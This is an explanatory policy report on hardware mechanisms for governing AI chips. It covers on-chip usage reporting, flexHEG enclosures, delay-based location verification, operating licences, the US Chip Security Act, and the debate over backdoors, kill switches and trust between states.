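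Checking transcripts is probably the hardest part. Researchers have already forged transcripts that fool earlier versions of the test. Here, the forger would also know the real transcript and might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that recording weights on the chip is one to five years away and that proving transcripts is one to three years away. It also says that recording weights is probably worth trying on existing chips, despite their weaker security.

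### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Another proposal would move the measurement out of the accelerator's own firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes a design called flexHEG. The design, summarised in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would put each powerful AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. This guarantee processor could count operations, stop the chip at an agreed limit, or prove to an inspector, without revealing the model or its data, that a run had followed a rule.

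The design would meet most of the conditions for a trustworthy usage report. A dedicated processor would produce the count and could sign it inside the enclosure, so an altered driver could not change it. The processor would also have access to the instructions themselves, which would give it a better basis for distinguishing training from other work. The list of chips would still have to be complete, because older accelerators without an enclosure would report nothing.

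The processor would have firmware too, and whoever could sign that firmware could change the rules. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend an open root of trust such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which would let both sides examine the design. An agreement between the US and China might require both governments to sign the firmware, but then either could block an urgent security fix.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers retrofitting existing hardware as well as building the protection into new chips. One option is to repurpose the network interface controller. This makes sense for large training runs, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the controller could stop the run by blocking that data. It would be less effective against work that fits on a single server.

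Ansari raises two objections to the enclosed design. It has a single point of failure, so an attacker who defeats the guarantee processor defeats the whole design. Passing all data entering or leaving the accelerator through another processor might also slow training, but nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown.

Petrie's alternative avoids the single point of failure by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would take up less than 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. But no single protective boundary surrounds the blocks, so each one is exposed to physical attack.

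None of this is close to deployment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls flexHEGs conceptual, and Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which broadly favours governing AI through hardware, acknowledges that full on-chip governance is not yet available for most hardware. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. If development began at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in place between 2032 and 2034. For the next few years, Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, even though these counters are the weakest option against an operator trying to cheat.

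## Location checks and operating licences

Proving where a chip is should be easier than proving what it has computed, because no signal travels faster than light. In a delay-based location check, a landmark (a server at a known location) sends the chip a random challenge. The chip answers using a protected key that identifies it, and the landmark times the round trip. A fast answer shows that whatever holds the key is nearby. GPS would not work as well, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, because its signals are too weak to get inside data centres and are easy to fake.

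### From milliseconds to kilometres

The landmark can calculate the greatest possible distance to the chip:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km. A 10-millisecond round trip between a landmark and a chip therefore puts the chip within about 1,500 km of the landmark at light speed, or 1,000 km in fibre. If several landmarks measure round trips to the chip, it must be where all their circles overlap.

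Suppose an exporter sells a GPU to a data centre in Singapore, where there is also a landmark. Shenzhen, where a smuggler might take the GPU, is about 2,600 km away.

| Round trip | Limit at light speed | Limit in fibre | Could the GPU be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only over a link faster than ordinary fibre |
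| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

An operator can delay the answer, but that only makes the GPU seem farther away. A slow answer proves very little, since a GPU in Singapore with a poor network connection could also take 30 milliseconds. A regulator therefore has to require a fast answer and follow up when it doesn't get one.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that operators could also shorten response times by using private fibre and other fast links. This would defeat a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, which include detours and congestion, but not one that relies only on the physical limit on signal speed. For example, if the system treated any response within 35 milliseconds as coming from South-East Asia, a response from Shenzhen that took 27 milliseconds over a direct line would pass.

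Each millisecond the chip takes to compute its answer adds 100 km to the limit in fibre, so a full attestation report would be a poor choice of answer. The chip can instead commit to a set of random values in advance, combine them with the challenge in one very quick step, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards. The landmark times only the quick step. The chip's firmware has to keep the random values secret until the exchange is over, or the operator could give them to an accomplice's computer next to the landmark.

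### Tests on real machines

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports location tests on rented GPUs. The two most accurate tests used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices, as landmarks.

| Machine tested | Landmarks used | Smallest circle (radius) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with a B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of its claimed site, with all 11 false sites rejected |
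| Server with a V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of its claimed site, with all 11 false sites rejected |
| Server in Sofia, using fewer and more distant landmarks | 30 | 3,168 km | Accepted Sofia, but also Reykjavik |

Accuracy depended mostly on the distance to the nearest landmark. An accuracy of 270 km is enough to distinguish Shenzhen from Singapore, but not from Hong Kong, which is just across the border.

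The B200 test began with 169 landmarks. The researchers discarded one because it reported a response time that was impossible for its registered location. A system can outvote a few bad landmarks this way, but an attacker who controlled many of them could make a chip appear almost anywhere.

These tests measured distance well but did not establish which chip was answering. In the B200 test, the reply came from an open network port on the server, not from the GPU, and nobody was trying to cheat. A demonstration on H100s came closest to testing the full method, using the GPUs' own keys and servers rented from Google as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the demonstration rudimentary.

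Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two sources quoted by Reuters. That suggests the method is practical at scale, although Google is checking its own data centres and so has no reason to falsify the results.

### Whoever holds the key

A location check shows where the key is, which is normally inside the GPU. An operator who extracted the key could put a copy in a cheap computer in Singapore, send the GPU to Shenzhen, and still pass the check. TEE.fail extracted a key from a server processor, but not from a GPU.

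The key also has to be in a chip that stays with the GPU. Avellar and Grunewald suggest storing it in "a trusted platform module (TPM) or similar solution". A TPM on the server's motherboard would be a mistake, because the operator could remove the GPU and leave the TPM in place.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose replacing the key with a fingerprint, meaning small physical differences that distinguish one GPU from another. In small tests, they re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs. The topology study also uses fingerprints, based on how long each part of the GPU takes to reach memory. It combines the fingerprint and the location measurements in one certificate, but does not prove that both came from the same place. Collecting a full set of memory timings on the B200 took about 2.5 seconds, which is long enough to relay them from the other side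 of the world. For a fingerprint to replace a key, the GPU would have to produce it within the few milliseconds that the landmark is timing.

Firmware integrity is essential against some ways of cheating and irrelevant to others:

| How the check could fail | Does firmware integrity help? |
|---|---|
| Altered firmware copies the key out of the GPU | Yes, and it is essential unless the hardware hides the key from firmware |
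| Altered firmware releases the secret values early | Yes, and it is essential |
| Someone extracts the key with laboratory equipment | No, because this needs physical protection |
| A server in Singapore relays the challenge to a GPU in Shenzhen | No, but the extra distance makes the answer late |
| The operator disconnects the GPU or keeps it in a box | No |
| A customer in China uses the GPU over the internet | No |

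Altered firmware that used the key without revealing it would not falsify the location, because the answer would still come from the GPU. A location check therefore relies much less on firmware than a usage report does.

Chips in transit are harder to deal with because they cannot respond to a location check until someone installs them, and much smuggling happens before that. In October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). A regulator could set a deadline for each chip's first check, but honest buyers also leave servers in boxes for months, so a deadline short enough to hinder smugglers would raise many false alarms.

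Location checks also miss remote access. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Chinese companies that rent computing power from overseas data centres with NVIDIA chips. Those chips would pass every location check because they are in their authorised locations. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals.

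### Inspections to back up the check

Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation that has made much of the case for delay-based checks. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as highly effective and not invasive, but recommend using them as a first line of detection. A suspicious result would lead to a video inspection or a visit.

They estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the landmarks would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Miller and Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also found in September 2026 that this method was the cheapest way to verify location.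 These estimates make cost a weak objection, though they exclude the inspections that would follow failed checks.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. An inspector picks a chip by serial number and gives the operator 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or other official site. The method doesn't depend on firmware, and it can cover chips that have never been switched on. Data centre operators already know how to swap out chips because some need replacing each year, about 0.45 per cent in a study of 1,056 GPUs.

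Inspection visits alone can fail. In the 2026 smuggling case involving people linked to Super Micro, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming an inspector's findings by switching on a chip and having it attest with its key. A replica could not do this, but the inspector would have to make sure the reply came from the machine in the room.

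### What the Chip Security Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version the same month. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on covered chips. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) in August allowed a year and required the mechanisms before a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

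Another draft submitted to the House Rules Committee accepts delay-based checks and audits, as well as certificates from a US-based company that keeps secure control of its chips. A company might therefore comply without changing any firmware. This makes the bill easier to implement, but passing it would not necessarily give regulators signed evidence from the chips.

The Senate bill would also require exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. The Commerce and Defense Departments would study further security mechanisms and reassess them each year for three years.

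The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the measure, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported bipartisan support. The last lawmaker whose agreement was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package. Eastland describes the current requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". The defence package still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for decades.

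### Chips that stop without a licence

The Act would help the government find a smuggled chip but would not stop the chip from working. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence. Firmware would limit or stop a chip unless the chip held a current permission signed by the licence issuer.

The simplest version has the chip ask a licensing server for permission whenever it starts. That would be awkward for clusters with no internet connection, and a network fault could stop a whole data centre. An offline licence avoids both problems. One could work like this:

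1. The manufacturer puts the issuer's public key in the chip and blocks all firmware versions that do not check licences.
2. The chip burns one fuse at the start of each day of use, because it has no reliable clock.
3. The operator sends the chip's identity and its current count of days to the issuer.
4. The issuer decides whether the operator has followed the rules, perhaps after a location check or an inspection, and signs a licence.
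5. The operator loads the licence over a network or from a memory stick.
6. The firmware checks the signature and compares the licence with the fuses. If the chip has reached its limit, the firmware slows or stops it.

The licence itself can be very short:

licence = Sign(issuer's key; chip identity, last permitted day of use)

Suppose a chip has run for 400 days and its new licence allows use up to day 490. Loading the licence twice gains the operator nothing, because the limit is still day 490. If the licence instead added 90 days to an allowance, the chip would have to store a record of which licences it had already used.

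Five years of daily use would take about 1,800 fuses, or 230 bytes. The chip has to burn each fuse at the start of the day. If it waited until the end, an operator could cut the power every evening and never use up a day. But an honest operator whose chip restarts unexpectedly might lose part of a day's allowance.

A smuggler can ignore a location check and keep using the GPU. An operating licence addresses this problem because a GPU whose licence cannot be renewed eventually becomes useless, even if nobody finds it.

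#### Dependence on firmware

Licensing fails if an operator can run an older, genuine firmware version that does not check licences. Rollback protection therefore has to be in place before the chip leaves the factory, because operators of chips already sold could refuse an update that adds it.

Genuine new software can break a restriction too. In 2021 NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed the cryptocurrency mining limit from some RTX 3060 graphics cards. A flaw in the running firmware could also let an operator skip the licence check.

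The issuer's key would be an extremely valuable target because a thief could use it to license every chip that trusted it. If the issuer lost the key, those chips would stop working as their licences expired. Requiring signatures from two issuers would make theft harder but would also let either issuer block renewals.

#### The cost of a wrongful shutdown

If a licensing error stopped a cluster of 10,000 GPUs for one day, the operator would lose 240,000 GPU-hours, worth $720,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. An error that stopped a million GPUs would cost $72 million a day, not counting harm to the hospitals, banks and others that depended on them. Wrongly stopping even a few GPUs could halt a training job that uses thousands.

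Longer licences reduce this risk. If each licence lasts 90 days and the operator renews it every 30 days, the chip always has at least 60 days left, enough to keep running through a long outage at the issuer. But a smuggler who took the chip just after a renewal could also use it for 90 days. Slowing an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it would limit the damage from mistakes, though a smuggler might accept a slower chip.

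Licences can cover more than time. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes certifying chips whose hardware makes them less useful in restricted places or for prohibited purposes, and tightening export controls only on less secure chips. One mechanism it suggests is selling chips in fixed sets. If firmware stopped a chip from exchanging data with chips outside its set, a smuggler could not easily combine small purchases into a training cluster.

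### Backdoors and kill switches

Supporters of the Chip Security Act point mainly to how much smuggling existing controls have missed. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that China's AI industry relies heavily on American technology and illicit purchases, according to Asianet Newsable. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted NVIDIA chips to China through universities and South-East Asian intermediaries. Some supporters also expect the Act to help exports. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the US could sell AI technology more widely if it were confident that chips reached their intended buyers.

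NVIDIA mainly objects to built-in controls that somebody else can use. In August 2025 it published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The company compared such controls with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip with built-in access for investigators. Researchers soon found flaws in that chip. A hacker or hostile government that gained control of a kill switch could disable many data centres at once. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that even mandatory location features could create new vulnerabilities.

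Supporters reply that the Act does not require a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The reply is convincing for a simple location check, which only needs the chip to answer a challenge. Even that check carries the risk of ordinary bugs, because the chip has to process a message from outside.

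NVIDIA's objection is much stronger against operating licences, which are in one respect worse for the operator than a kill switch. An operator can block a kill switch command by disconnecting the network, but disconnecting does nothing to stop a licence from disabling a chip, because the chip is disabled when no renewal arrives.

NVIDIA may have taken different positions in private and in public on whether location checks are feasible. Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet the Act's requirements, but never put this in writing. Infobae reports that NVIDIA has not confirmed this. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible. NVIDIA has since decided to require Fleet Intelligence at some foreign cloud companies, which makes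 it hard to argue that no form of location check is feasible. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party* reports that, according to Moolenaar, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has softened his opposition to laws against diversion.

China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over its H20 chips, which NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that US experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in NVIDIA's chips, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). NVIDIA denied this, and no public evidence shows that the H20 has a remote shutdown feature.

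The concern has a reasonable basis, however. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, suggests that regulators might one day remotely lock or throttle chips in restricted places. A Chinese buyer who read that and saw Congress debating location checks could reasonably wonder what a later firmware update would do. Transformer reports that critics of the Act worry that foreign buyers who distrust American chips might turn to suppliers such as China's Huawei.

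### Evidence for a state that distrusts the maker

If China agreed to location checks on American chips as part of a treaty, it would want to know that the checks revealed only what the treaty allowed and that the chips had no hidden shutdown mechanism. NVIDIA's signature on the firmware would not assure China of either, because NVIDIA is the company China distrusts.

The first question is easier. Both countries could run landmarks and compare their measurements, so neither would have to trust the other's servers. China could also place its chips behind a filter that let through only short messages of a fixed format. These messages would have little room for hidden information, because the challenge would be random and the chip's answer should depend only on the challenge and the chip's key. Petrie and colleagues describe a more private arrangement, in which the chip measures its own distance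 from landmarks and reports only that it is in an allowed area. Firmware integrity is then essential, because the chip's firmware, rather than the landmark, determines whether the chip passes.

It is much harder to prove that a chip has no hidden shutdown feature. Each kind of evidence covers only part of the chip:

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published source code and reproducible builds | What the approved firmware does | Hidden circuits |
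| A public signing log | Whether the maker has issued a special version, if the chip refuses unlogged firmware | What each version does |
| An open design for the root of trust | How the security circuits should work | The rest of the chip, and any change during manufacture |
| Laboratory examination of chips chosen at random | Whether the security circuits match the published design | Changes elsewhere among billions of transistors |
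| A strict network filter | Whether a remote command could reach the chip | A shutdown triggered by a timer or by particular data |

China would do best to combine several of these measures. It should wait until after delivery to choose which chips to examine, and make the choice itself, so that the maker could not prepare clean samples. The network filter would probably give the most protection for the least effort, because it works even if the chip contains a hidden receiver for shutdown commands.

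Another option is to leave the accelerator untrusted and add a component that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a flexHEG enclosure whose only function would be to prove a chip's location. It estimates that development would take one to two years, and that mass production and fitting the enclosures to existing chips would take another year. Both countries could inspect the enclosure's small security processor in detail, although China would still need the network filter to guard against a shutdown feature in the accelerator itself.

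Technical evidence could not make an operating licence from a single foreign issuer acceptable to a country that fears being cut off, because the issuer could refuse to renew the licence even if the firmware worked perfectly. The country could ask for a joint issuer, or for several years of licences in advance. Advance licences would protect it from a sudden cut-off, but would also let it break the agreement for several years before its chips stopped working.
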